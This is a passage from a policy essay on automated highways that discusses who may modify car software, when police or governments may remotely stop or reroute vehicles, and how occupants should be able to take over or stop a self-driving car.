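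### When one owner's change affects strangers

A signature check rejects any program that isn't signed with an approved key, whether it is an attacker's program or an owner's improvement. One answer is to let owners add a key that works only in their own car, as many personal computers allow. But the owner can still install something harmful, and a popular add-on can put the same fault into thousands of cars.

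The earlier car-following example shows why ownership alone cannot settle who may change a car's behavior on a shared road. Suppose every car keeps a headway of 1.5 seconds, and some owners shorten theirs to 1.0 second to stop other cars cutting in. One such car has little effect. But if more than about 39 percent of the cars have the shorter headway, the slowest disturbances grow along the lane, even though each owner could truthfully claim that their own change had done no measurable harm.

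The same arithmetic applies if a carmaker that builds 40 percent of the cars shortens their headway with a properly signed update. So the highway needs common limits on any setting that affects the lane, and these must apply to manufacturers as well as owners.

### Four compromises

The most promising compromise is to let repair shops read every fault code without letting them change how the car steers. Diagnostics and driving control are hard to separate cleanly, though, because many ordinary repairs involve changing settings as well as reading codes. After replacing a windscreen, for example, a mechanic may have to recalibrate the camera behind it, and a mistake could shift the car's estimate of where its lane is.

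Wiens and colleagues propose that manufacturers stop requiring secure gateways for regular repairs. That would remove an obstacle for mechanics, but also a defence against attacks like the one on the Jeep. Keeping the gateway but ending the manufacturer's monopoly on opening it would be safer. An independent body could give a registered mechanic permission to open it on one car, for a few hours, while the car is parked and the mechanic is beside it. The car could then test its own calibration before it joins the highway. The pending House bill would also introduce standards for calibrating driver assistance systems, according to Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions*. Most of the shops that Wiens and colleagues surveyed lack the equipment to calibrate these systems.

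Certifying third-party software is harder. If a program supports 250 car models and has six releases a year, a regulator would have 1,500 combinations to certify annually. The regulator could instead certify a small guard program that limits steering, braking and headway, and let developers change everything else. This works reasonably well for openpilot, because the driver is supposed to notice its mistakes. It is not enough for an ADS, because a car can stay within its limits on sharp braking and still hit a stopped truck by not braking at all. Software that drives without supervision would need a full assessment on each type of car, which a volunteer project probably could not afford.

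A tamper-evident log of changes would be cheap by comparison. Investigators could use it to learn which software a car was running before a crash and who had approved it. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, China's highest court issued guidance in September 2026 that lets courts require companies to hand over complete automated-driving records when the courts need them to establish the cause of a crash. A log cannot stop a dangerous change, though. To protect privacy, it should record software versions and settings, not journeys. Wiens and colleagues describe a reporter's family who found that a data broker held details of 203 of their trips, even though General Motors' app had shown that they were not enrolled in its monitoring programme.

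An owner's right to refuse an update is reasonable if refusing has consequences. Under European sales law, a buyer who does not install an update within a reasonable time can already lose the right to complain about faults it would have prevented. On an automated highway, an owner who declined a safety repair could keep the car but would have to use other roads. The operator would also need to let owners postpone updates for a while. If it admitted only cars with that morning's release, nobody could wait to see whether the release was faulty, and a staged rollout would be impossible. Accepting both the current version and the previous one would avoid this, unless the previous one is dangerous.

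The right to refuse an update would be of little use if manufacturers combined repairs with changes that owners have good reason to reject. If Xiaomi had put its power limit in the same update as a brake repair, owners would have had to accept both or neither. Manufacturers should have to send safety repairs separately, so that owners who refuse to give up a feature can still get their brakes repaired.

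## Should police and governments be able to stop or redirect vehicles?

Approving new software can take weeks, but police following a stolen car or firefighters at a burning tanker need vehicles to stop or change route within minutes. Debate about giving officials that ability often treats three different powers as one. Police may want to stop a suspect's car, emergency services may want to clear all automated vehicles from an area, and a government may want to disable vehicles in bulk or fear that a foreign government could. A good argument for one of these powers may not justify another, because wrongly stopping one car harms a few people, while a wrongful bulk command could halt a country's traffic.

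### One suspect's car

General Motors has offered a slowdown service for stolen cars since its 2009 models, through its subsidiary OnStar. The owner reports the theft to the police, and OnStar locates the car by satellite. Once officers have the car in sight and judge the road safe, they ask OnStar to send a command that reduces engine power. The car loses speed gradually, and the thief can still steer and brake. In October 2009, OnStar slowed a stolen Chevrolet Tahoe during a chase in Visalia, California, and the thief got out and ran.

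The service has several safeguards. The owner has asked for help, officers can see the car and the traffic around it, and someone at a private company has to send the command.

In January 2014, the civil liberties group Statewatch published a work programme from ENLETS, a network of police technology specialists from European Union countries. One project aimed to develop remote stopping equipment that could become standard in every new car on the European market. The stated reason was that fleeing drivers endanger the public and police often have no safe way to stop them. Unlike OnStar's customers, car owners would not have chosen the equipment, and police could have used it to stop an owner who was a suspect. The proposal did not become an EU requirement.

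### The American "kill switch" law

The most prominent American argument about stopping cars is over Section 24220 of the 2021 infrastructure act, which does not require any remote command. It directs NHTSA to require technology against drunk driving in new passenger cars. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, quotes the law's definition of this technology. It must monitor how someone drives for signs of impairment, detect a blood alcohol level at or above the legal limit, or do both. It must work passively, which NHTSA takes to mean without any action by the people in the car. If it detects impairment or a blood alcohol level at or above the limit, it must be able to "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation".

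The definition does not mention a radio link or the police. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn't Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* and Hughes's *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (2026) reject the popular claim that the government will be able to switch off people's cars.

Critics use the name because the car could refuse to drive. An opinion piece in CBT News, a site for car dealers, objects that the system would act before any wrongdoing, on assumptions rather than certainty. Their concern about mistakes is reasonable. NHTSA reports that Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and warns that even 99.9 percent accuracy could mean millions to tens of millions of errors. If the system checks once per trip and wrongly flags one sober trip in 1,000, the number is higher still, at about 227 million sober trips stopped or restricted a year. NHTSA also cites an estimate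 of 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020, so even if the system caught all of them, most of its interventions would be against sober drivers.

Impaired-driving prevention technology could also save many lives. Drunk-driving crashes killed 12,429 people in 2023, about 30 percent of American road deaths. *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology Fact Sheet* (2023), from the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving, cites an insurance industry estimate that the technology would save more than 10,100 lives a year once it was standard. But NHTSA found no production car that can passively measure alcohol at the legal limit, and knows of no technology that comes close to 99.9 percent accuracy.

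The law set a November 2024 deadline for the rule, with a possible extension of up to three years. NHTSA's February 2026 report gives no date for issuing it. In January, the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against an amendment to cut off the rule's funding (Hoodline, 2026). In July, a Republican congressman was promoting a bill to repeal the mandate on privacy and cost grounds, according to *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'* (McGreevy, 2026). NHTSA had not issued regulations by late October, according to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026). Carmakers would have two to three years to comply with a final rule, so one issued in December 2026 would not bind them before late 2028.

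The law could still make remote stopping easier, because every new car would contain a part designed to prevent driving, and whoever controls the car's updates might be able to trigger it. NHTSA lists cybersecurity among the problems it has to solve before proposing a rule. It also warns that stopping an impaired driver's car in its lane could have serious unintended consequences. On an automated highway, a car carrying a drunk passenger would not need to be stopped, provided the ADS kept driving after the exit or parked the car there.

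### Clearing an area in California

Emergency services usually want automated vehicles to leave an area or stay out of it. Emergency geofencing lets an official send a company a message that marks out such an area, and the company then directs its cars to avoid it. California's rules on this have been in force since 1 July 2026. Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024), a copy of the statute, sets these time limits for companies that run cars with no human operator on board:

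| What the company must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Answer its phone line for emergency officials | 30 seconds |
| Connect an official beside a car to remote staff through the car's voice device | 30 seconds |
| Direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area | 2 minutes after the message |
| Give an agency what it needs to start sending such messages | 30 business days |

Remote staff must be able to immobilise a car, move it as an official directs, or let the official move it. If a car has an override system that lets someone at the scene move it, the company must give police and firefighters access to the system and train them to use it. Heavy commercial trucks are exempt from the rules on voice devices and override access, which would be a significant gap on a highway with automated freight.

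The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, and the statute sets no deadline for the cars to leave. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) narrowed its draft after commenters objected that it went beyond the statute, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. But the DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), describes the rule as stricter. It says cars already inside the zone must exit, no others may enter, and violations may lead to permit restrictions or suspension.

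Two minutes is reasonable on a city street but slow on a highway, where a car at 30 m/s travels 3.6 km in that time. In the earlier example with a 1.5-second headway, 69 cars in each lane would reach the scene before the company had to tell them to avoid it. A highway operator would need roadside equipment or nearby cars to pass on the warning within seconds.

Enforcement is also weak. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to certify that their staff can answer within 30 seconds. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, criticised this reliance on self-certification and asked for monthly figures on how many calls got through within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes. This request is sensible, because one dispatcher waited 53 minutes during the 2025 blackout. Police can issue a notice when an automated car breaks a traffic law, but California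 State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that the notice carries no specified penalty. The DMV's power to reduce a company's fleet, area or hours is more useful. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so in 2023 it had to negotiate a voluntary 50 percent fleet reduction with the robotaxi company Cruise.

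Federal pressure has focused on how the cars themselves behave. In a letter to developers on 8 July, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers. Some had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. The agency denied that these were rare edge cases, called for meetings by the end of the month and threatened enforcement. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* adds that the agency had begun work on safety guidance and national performance standards. Nine days after the letter, the robotaxi company Zoox recalled software because smoke might confuse its cars (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox Issues Software Recall Because Its Robotaxis May Be Confused By Smoke*).

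Texas also moved to require licences and emergency response plans (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). San Diego's council was still asking for more safeguards in September (Trevellyan, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, 2026).

NHTSA was right to start with the car, because a car that recognises a fire engine can react without a network connection and before anyone has had time to send a message. Geofencing is still useful for cars too far away to detect the scene.

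### Two buses inside a mountain

The fear of bulk disabling became more concrete in 2025, when Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* explains that the testers worked inside a mountain, isolated from outside signals. They wanted to know whether the cameras could send pictures out and whether the manufacturer could affect a bus remotely.

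Neither bus had cameras connected to the internet. The VDL could not receive over-the-air updates, but Yutong could access its bus through a Romanian SIM card for updates and diagnostics, including the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The testers did not find that Yutong could drive it, and Ruter found no evidence that anyone had misused the access, according to ScandAsia.

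Yutong called remote control of its buses "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The company said the bus's communication unit has no physical connection to steering, propulsion or braking. It said updates need the operator's approval and change only comfort, display and diagnostic functions.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as control. A manufacturer that cannot steer a bus may still be able to stop it by cutting battery power, even with no direct link to the motor. The Danish operator Movia told Fortune (2025) that later findings from Norwegian advisers showed neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus, but this does not clearly rule out stopping it. Yutong's account of what updates can change is also hard to reconcile with Ruter's finding about the power supply.

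Movia also stressed that the problem affects all vehicles with this kind of electronics, wherever they are made. The comparison between the two buses supports this, because only one of them accepted remote updates. A Dutch bus with the same access would have had the same weakness, though a hostile government might have less influence over its maker.

Bus-News notes that the Yutong bus has a single connection to the outside world, so Ruter's staff can isolate it by removing the SIM card. Ruter also began installing equipment that delays incoming signals so that staff can inspect an update before it reaches the bus. This lets the operator block an update without having to trust the manufacturer. Ruter warned that later buses, with more driver assistance and more closely connected systems, would be harder to isolate.

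### Banning the supplier

A US Commerce Department rule from January 2025 excludes certain suppliers of the systems that connect a car to the outside world and the software that drives it. The department was concerned that a foreign government could force a supplier to hand over data or manipulate cars remotely. The rule bans software with a sufficient link to China or Russia from model year 2027, and connection hardware with such a link from model year 2030. Manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control also may not sell new connected cars in the United States from model year 2027, even if they build them there. The rule covers passenger vehicles of up to about 4.5 tonnes, and the department left buses and heavy trucks for later.

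European authorities have moved more slowly. After the Oslo test became public, Britain's transport department began to examine whether Yutong could remotely disable its buses in Britain. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed revising the EU's Cybersecurity Act in a way that would let it restrict high-risk suppliers in important sectors, including connected and automated vehicles. *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, treats any vehicle that can receive remote updates as a possible national security risk.

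A supplier ban removes one government's easiest way to disable cars, but it doesn't remove the ability to disable them remotely. An American carmaker's servers could still reach every car it had sold, and a foreign intelligence service could try to break into those servers. Ruter's isolation equipment protects against both a hostile supplier and a hacked one.

### The case against built-in access

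In 2015, fifteen computer security specialists, including Neumann and Ross Anderson, published *Keys Under Doormats* in response to demands that police be able to read encrypted messages. They argued that such access would mean abandoning good security practices such as deleting keys after use, make systems more complex and so more prone to flaws, and create a store of keys that serious attackers would want. They also asked which governments would get access to a product sold worldwide. Neumann added in his *Communications of the ACM* column that customers would look for secure products elsewhere.

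Outsiders can exploit access built for police. In 2004 and 2005, intruders secretly switched on the police wiretapping function in Vodafone's Greek network and used it to listen to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

The concerns about complexity, attractive targets for attackers and foreign governments also apply to cars. A car may cross several European borders in a day, and each country's police could demand the same access. The argument about deleting keys doesn't apply as well, because stopping a car does not require anyone to keep the keys to old messages.

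A phone company can design a messaging service that it cannot read, but a car manufacturer needs remote access to repair its cars' software. Since that access already exists, the question is whether governments should get their own. When police ask the manufacturer to act, as they do with OnStar, they add no new way into the car. A separate police channel gives attackers a second target and removes the company employee who might refuse a suspicious request.

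Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria's *Who controls the off switch?* (2010) is closer to the problem of bulk disabling. It concerns smart electricity meters, which let a power company cut off a customer remotely. The companies wanted this ability mostly for customers who did not pay their bills. Anderson and Fuloria pointed out that once tens of millions of homes had these meters, an enemy who gained access could black out a country without attacking any power stations. They suggested sharing control among several parties, keeping backup keys, limiting the rate of disconnections and letting people override the switch locally.

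Cars could have the same problem. A command that police want for a few hundred suspects a year would need a receiver in millions of cars. The command could do harm through any of those receivers, but it would be useful only for stopping the suspects.

### What access could achieve

Police chases are dangerous enough to justify looking for alternatives. The San Francisco Chronicle counted more than 3,300 deaths in American police chases from 2017 to 2022, including over 500 bystanders. If slowing fleeing vehicles remotely prevented a tenth of those deaths, it would save about 55 lives a year.

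This benefit would be smaller on an automated highway, because an ADS keeps to the speed limit whoever is on board. Police who knew where a suspect's car was going could wait for it at the exit. A suspect who had altered the car to drive faster could also have disconnected its antenna. Remote stopping therefore works best on unmodified cars, which are the least likely to outrun the police.

Stopping a vehicle used as a weapon is a more compelling reason, but such attacks usually leave too little time to intervene remotely. In Nice in July 2016, a man drove a truck nearly 2 km along a crowded promenade and killed 86 people. A truck at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres in 30 seconds, the time California gives companies just to answer the phone. Someone would also have to identify which truck to stop. In Berlin that December, another attacker drove a truck into a Christmas market and killed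 12 people. German media reported that the truck's automatic braking system stopped it after 70 to 80 metres, which required no remote connection or information about the attacker. Better automatic braking, protected against tampering, would probably save more people in these attacks than a police command.

### Testing the safeguards

American police generally need only reasonable suspicion to stop a car, so requiring a warrant for a remote stop would be stricter than current law. The stricter rule makes sense because an officer normally has to be near the car, which limits how many stops a police force can make, and a remote command removes that limit. When someone has just stolen a car, the owner's consent could replace the warrant. For other emergencies, a judge could review the order the next day. Warrants do not suit geofencing, because it targets no suspect and there may be no time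 to get one, as in a fire. Requiring a warrant protects against an intruder only if the car or its operator can check that a court issued it.

Requiring several approvals helps protect against both intruders and dishonest officials. Suppose a police officer requests a stop, a court official approves it and the car's operator sends it. If an attacker has a one in 100 chance of deceiving each of them, and the three chances are independent, the chance of deceiving all three is one in a million. But if all three use the same website, one break-in may be enough. Each approval also takes time, which matters little when a car is still 20 km from its exit.

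A rate limit is the most valuable protection against a mass attack. If a police service can stop at most 20 cars an hour in a fleet of a million, an intruder who controls the service for ten hours can stop only 200 cars instead of all of them. To enforce the limit, a separate tamper-resistant device that the intruder doesn't control could sign at most 20 orders an hour. The cars would reject any order that lacks its signature or names more than one car. Geofencing has to reach many cars at once, so its limits should apply to area and duration. In the earlier example, an order covering 100 km of a three-lane highway would reach about 5,800 cars, so it should need a second approval.

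Even 20 cars an hour is too many if they stop in traffic, since three cars can block a three-lane road. So each car has to check the order against its surroundings. It should treat "stop" as an instruction to leave the traffic and reach a minimal risk condition, and should reject any command to cut power at speed. A false order would then delay the passengers without causing a pile-up. The check also delays the stop, so the command suits arrests better than attacks in progress.

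Public logs can expose misuse that the other safeguards miss. If one police department stopped 400 cars in a month and a similar one nearby stopped two, journalists and courts would have reason to investigate the first. The log should record who requested and approved each order, the reason, the area and the duration, with publication delayed where an investigation requires it. It should not include where a named person was travelling.

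California's geofencing law has few of these protections. An official must give a duration, but the statute sets no maximum duration or area, requires no public log and includes no procedure for companies to verify the sender. The message can be as simple as a street address sent by a common method of communication. Companies can and should verify officials when they set up the service with each agency, because a hoaxer could otherwise clear a street or send traffic into one.

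These safeguards cannot make a bulk stop command safe. A rate limit would defeat the command's purpose, and a single break-in could affect every car. It is also hard to think of an emergency that requires a bulk stop. A government can order fleet operators to suspend service, and it can close the highway's entrances while the cars already on it continue to their exits. If no car has more than 50 km left to travel and traffic moves at 30 m/s, the road will be empty within 28 minutes.

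## How should a person in the vehicle be able to stop it or take over?

In an emergency, someone in a self-driving car might want to take over or have the car stop. Taking over means steering, braking and accelerating in place of the automated driving system (ADS). If the person requests a stop instead, the ADS keeps driving until the car is stationary. A sober, licensed adult sitting behind a steering wheel can do either, but a child, a drunk passenger or a rider in a taxi without pedals can only request a stop.

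Research since the 1997 San Diego demonstration mostly supports the Berkeley team's decision to prevent drivers from taking control while the gaps between cars are short. Because drivers can't take over then, a good way to stop the car is more important.

### Seventeen seconds or three?

In July 2016 the journalist John Quain reported that drivers of Level 3 cars took an average of 17 seconds to respond when they had to take over. At 65 mph, a car travels about 1,620 feet (494 metres) in that time. The 17-second average comes from test-track experiments by Virginia Tech, which NHTSA published in 2015 as *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts*.

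The 17 seconds applied to a staged alert, which began with a mild notice to prepare for manual driving and became more insistent if the driver did nothing. A driver could reasonably finish reading an email before taking over. When the car gave an urgent alert instead, drivers took over within a few seconds.

In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues found a mean take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. A car at 65 mph travels 79 metres in that time. Many of the studies put people in a simulator and gave them an urgent problem, such as a stationary car a few seconds ahead. People responded sooner when the situation was more urgent or when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, and later if they were holding a phone or looking at something other than the road.

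The two results are therefore compatible, because the 17-second figure is for people who had time to spare, while the meta-analysis is mostly about people who had to respond quickly. A 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton supports this explanation. In it, 26 drivers who faced no emergency took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control.

Neither average is a safe basis for designing a highway, because the slowest drivers matter most. Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. About one takeover in 370 would then take more than 10 seconds, or about 27 a day on a highway with 10,000 daily takeovers.

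### After the driver takes the wheel

Most of these studies measure the time until the driver first steers, brakes or presses a button, which is a poor measure of how well they then drive. In a 2013 simulator study, Christian Gold and colleagues warned some drivers five seconds before they reached an obstacle and others seven seconds before. The drivers with less warning reacted sooner but generally made worse decisions. A designer who aimed only for fast takeovers would have chosen the shorter warning.

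Drivers take much longer to regain steady control than to make their first response. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after a simulated automated drive. At 30 m/s, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time.

Even a driver who is watching the road may fail to act. In a 2018 test-track study led by Trent Victor, 76 people supervised a car with very reliable driver assistance. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's limits. Near the end, the car approached a dummy car or a large bag in its lane and did not respond. Twenty-one drivers, or 28 percent, hit the object while looking at it. They apparently expected the car to deal with it.

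Newer work has mostly looked at what people do before a takeover. A 2022 meta-analysis by Bradley Weaver and Patricia DeLucia in *Human Factors* found that tasks competing for the driver's eyes and hands make takeovers worse. In 2020, Johanna Wörle and colleagues woke people from sleep in a simulator and found that they responded more slowly and drove worse than when they had stayed awake. This matters for an automated highway because sleeping on the way is one of its main attractions.

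In Berkeley's platoon, each car was less than a quarter of a second behind the one ahead, so even the 2.7-second average would have been too long, at more than ten times the gap between cars.

### Norman's case against partial automation

The cognitive scientist Don Norman (2016), in *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving*, argues that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete. People are bad at staying alert when nothing happens, and the better the automation, the less they have to do. Because fatal crashes are already rare, someone supervising a good system would almost never need to do anything important. If something went wrong, a driver would need at least 10 seconds to notice and understand it, during which a car at 60 mph travels about 270 metres. Even trained airline pilots can take minutes to work out a problem. Norman concludes that requiring drivers to be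 ready to take over is misguided, and favours full automation.

Norman's figure of 10 seconds is longer than the average in the meta-analysis, partly because most of the experiments alerted the driver. Norman's driver has to notice the problem without help, which is normal at Level 2. Even 10 seconds may be too optimistic, since some drivers in Victor's study did not respond at all.

Regulators accept part of the argument. In UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance, they warn that the better a system is, the more a driver is likely to trust it and the less they may supervise it. Norman and his co-authors wrongly described a 1988 Airbus crash in their paper as a struggle between the crew and the automation. Norman published a correction after an aviation safety expert pointed out that the captain had deliberately flown too low and too slowly. The argument about alertness doesn't depend on that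 crash.

The strongest reply is that a driver's inattention is dangerous only if the car depends on the driver. A Level 3 car that can stop by itself has a fallback when the driver is asleep, and a camera can check whether the driver is watching before the car hands over control. Some evidence also suggests that drivers cope. In 2019, an MIT team led by Lex Fridman reported that Tesla drivers had responded in time to thousands of difficult situations. But these drivers owned their cars and knew that researchers were recording them, and a later MIT study found that drivers looked away from the road for longer when the car's automation was on. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

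Norman has the better case for Level 2, where a person has to catch every mistake. His case is weaker for Level 3, where the car can stop by itself if the driver doesn't take over. Stopping may be fine on an empty road at night, but in a dense automated lane, one driver who fails to wake up would hold up everyone behind. An automated highway avoids most of this problem by never relying on a takeover while the car is in the lane, so only the handover at the exit has to go well.

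### Pressing stop in a platoon

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 10 metres apart, and a passenger in the front car presses a button that applies the brakes hard. The front car slows at 8 m/s² and stops in 30²/(2 × 8), or about 56 metres. The car behind starts braking 0.1 seconds later, far sooner than a human could, but its worn tyres limit it to 6 m/s². It travels 3 metres before it begins to brake and 75 metres while braking, or 78 metres in total.

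The rear car needs about 22 metres more road to stop than the front car but has only 10, so they collide. The crash happens 2.9 seconds after the front car starts braking, when the rear car is going 23 km/h faster. If a third car is following just as closely, it may hit them both.

If both cars brake at 3 m/s² instead, the only difference between them is the 0.1-second delay. The gap shrinks by 30 × 0.1 = 3 metres, and the cars stop 7 metres apart. The stop takes 10 seconds and 150 metres. That is about six seconds longer than the hard stop, but it avoids the rear-end collision.

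A stop button on a dense road should therefore request a coordinated stop. The car would signal by radio that it needs to stop, and the whole platoon would brake at a rate that the car with the weakest brakes can match. The cars at the back could start braking first. If each car starts 0.1 seconds before the one in front, every gap grows by 3 metres. If the radio fails and all the cars still brake equally hard, the gap is enough only if each car reacts within a third of a second.

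Often the platoon does not have to stop. The cars behind can open a gap while the passenger's car moves to the shoulder or continues to an exit. Which is better depends on why the passenger pressed the button. If the battery is on fire, everyone needs to get out quickly. If someone is having a heart attack, it might be better to keep going, since the car would reach an exit 5 km away in under three minutes and an ambulance could meet it there. A passenger therefore needs at least two choices, "stop as soon as it is safe" and "leave at the next exit". If they choose neither, the car should stop as soon as it safely can.

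European railways already work in a similar way. When a passenger on a moving train pulls the alarm, the driver has about 10 seconds to acknowledge it, and the train brakes automatically if the driver does not. The passenger's request always has an effect, but a driver who responds can see the track and choose where to stop, such as outside a tunnel or at the next station. On an automated highway, the ADS would choose where to stop.

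The coordinated stop creates a new risk because a car with altered software could send correctly signed but false stop requests to disrupt nearby cars. Other cars should therefore respond to a request only by making room or braking gently, and brake hard only when their own sensors detect a reason to.

### What the rules say about taking over

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. An amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the original speed limit of 60 km/h to 130 km/h and added lane changes. The driver can override the system at any time by braking harder than it does or by turning the wheel with more than a certain force. The force threshold prevents accidental overrides by a knee or a bag. If a collision is imminent, however, the system may reduce or suppress the driver's input.

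When the system asks the driver to take over, it also turns off any film or game on the car's own screens. If the driver does not respond, the car normally waits at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop. Ten seconds is several times the average in the meta-analysis, but it is only Norman's minimum for understanding a problem, and it is too short for many drivers to regain steady control.

UN Regulation 185 is broader, covering Level 3 and above, including vehicles without driver controls. The UN's vehicle forum approved it in June 2026 together with Global Technical Regulation 26, a matching text for countries that use a different system. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. But the formal notice (United Nations, 2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object, so Regulation 185 cannot take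 effect before the end of January 2027, and it will fail if more than a fifth of them object. The global technical regulation is not binding by itself, because each country decides whether to adopt it, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

Under the new texts, the person in the driving seat may not always be able to override the ADS, which reverses an important assumption of Regulation 157. Manufacturers must guard against foreseeable misuse, and Inside Global Tech gives disabling the manual controls while the ADS is driving as an example of a safeguard. The ADS also manages the handover of control, which includes checking whether the user is "suitably engaged", based on contact with the steering wheel and where the user is looking.

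Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group proposed amendments in October 2026 to make the procedure more detailed, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. The ADS would reduce its control gradually as the user took over, and could increase it again if the car began to respond unsafely. A hand on the wheel would no longer be necessary or sufficient. The user would have to be in a position to operate the controls, look at the relevant areas and respond appropriately. If the user didn't meet these conditions in time, the ADS would cancel the handover and bring the car to a mitigated risk condition, the new rules' term for a minimal risk condition. If the user had asked for the handover, the ADS could continue driving instead. In both cases, it would have to tell the user promptly that it had cancelled the handover and why.

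For systems that need no human fallback, the current wording could be misread as requiring the ADS to begin a handover whenever a user asks. The sponsors also propose clarifying that it should begin one only if the user is available to drive. This change is sensible because people drive badly in the first half-minute after taking over, and it is essential on a dense highway. But a takeover should be the only request the ADS can refuse. If a passenger asks to stop, the ADS should have to stop, though it may choose the place and the braking rate.

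The UN texts contain few numbers, and the global version sets no quantitative performance requirements, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must instead make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. That suits systems that differ widely, but an automated highway needs shared numerical requirements. If one maker's cars brake at 3 m/s² and another's at 6 m/s², cars in a platoon could collide even if each company has a convincing safety case.

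China's national standard GB 44721-2026 requires vehicles to have a control for deactivating the ADS. It also covers notices to users and how people interact with the system, TechNode reports. According to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026), the standard is mandatory and applies from 1 July 2027 to cars, buses and trucks at Levels 3 and 4, but not to automated parking. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the UN talks, China's representative says the standard builds on the draft global regulation and adds more detailed provisions.

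A control that deactivates the ADS is useful to someone who can drive, but for anyone else, switching the system off at speed would be a very dangerous way to stop. On an automated highway, the control should start a handover only if a capable driver is ready and the car has left the dense lanes. Otherwise, it should start a coordinated stop.

### The passenger's right to stop

The clearest rule for passengers is in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers driverless vehicles in defined areas, on fixed routes and in car parks. The automated driving system must give the people on board a way to request a minimal risk manoeuvre, which stops the vehicle in the safest possible place. During the manoeuvre, the vehicle should aim to slow at no more than 4 m/s² unless it has a severe fault, and it must tell its occupants and other road users what it is doing.

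This is much closer to a coordinated stop than to an emergency brake, although 4 m/s² could still be too much for a platoon with a heavily loaded vehicle. For vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, the regulation normally limits horizontal acceleration to 2.4 m/s². At this limit, a bus would need 12.5 seconds and about 188 metres to stop from 30 m/s, so a platoon with a bus might have to plan for that.

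After the stop, the car may move again only when a self-check or a member of staff has confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. If the company uses remote staff, passengers must have a video link to them. Passengers must also be able to get out of a stationary vehicle, and automatic doors must unlock in an emergency when it is safe.

The same regulation allows a vehicle that people can also drive manually to switch between modes only when it is stationary. This would suit an automated highway, because a sleepy driver could wake up properly in the parked car before taking over.

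Cars would need space to stop at exits while their drivers take over. Suppose three lanes carry 2,080 cars an hour each, the capacity in the earlier example with a 1.5-second headway. If 10 percent of the cars leave at one exit and all of them need a driver, 624 cars an hour have to stop there. If each stops for 30 seconds, they would occupy about five parking bays on average, so a dozen should cover most busy periods. If drivers needed two minutes, the average would be 21 bays, which is a modest amount of land for a motorway exit. Cars that can drive themselves on local roads would not have to stop.

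### Designing the control

A stop button that only sends a message to the main computer won't work if that computer has crashed. Carnegie Mellon's 1997 cars had a separate safety board that could cut the power to every actuator, but that works only if a driver can steer. If a driverless car is pointing one degree off course when it loses its steering, it drifts 2.6 metres sideways during a 150-metre stop, most of the way into the next lane. The button therefore needs a small backup computer with its own power supply, enough sensors to follow the lane and a separate connection to the brakes and steering. The backup computer would pass the request to the ADS, then stop the car itself if it detected no response within a second or two.

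The button should also stop the car without a network connection or a call to staff, though a call can follow. In Wuhan, some passengers found that the SOS function did not work when they needed it. The wiring should prevent an attacker who controls the car's modem from triggering or disabling the button. For the same reason, the backup computer should not accept over-the-air updates, at least while the car is on the highway.

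People will press the button by mistake. The 100 km stretch of three-lane highway in the earlier example holds about 5,800 cars. At one accidental press per 10,000 hours of travel, it would have one about every hour and 45 minutes. If each press stopped a lane for five minutes, a queue of about 1.4 km would form. If the car instead moved to the shoulder, other cars would lose only a few seconds. Covering the button or requiring a one-second press would prevent many of these mistakes. But the control has to work for a frightened child or someone with weak hands, so it should not need a code, a phone or much force.

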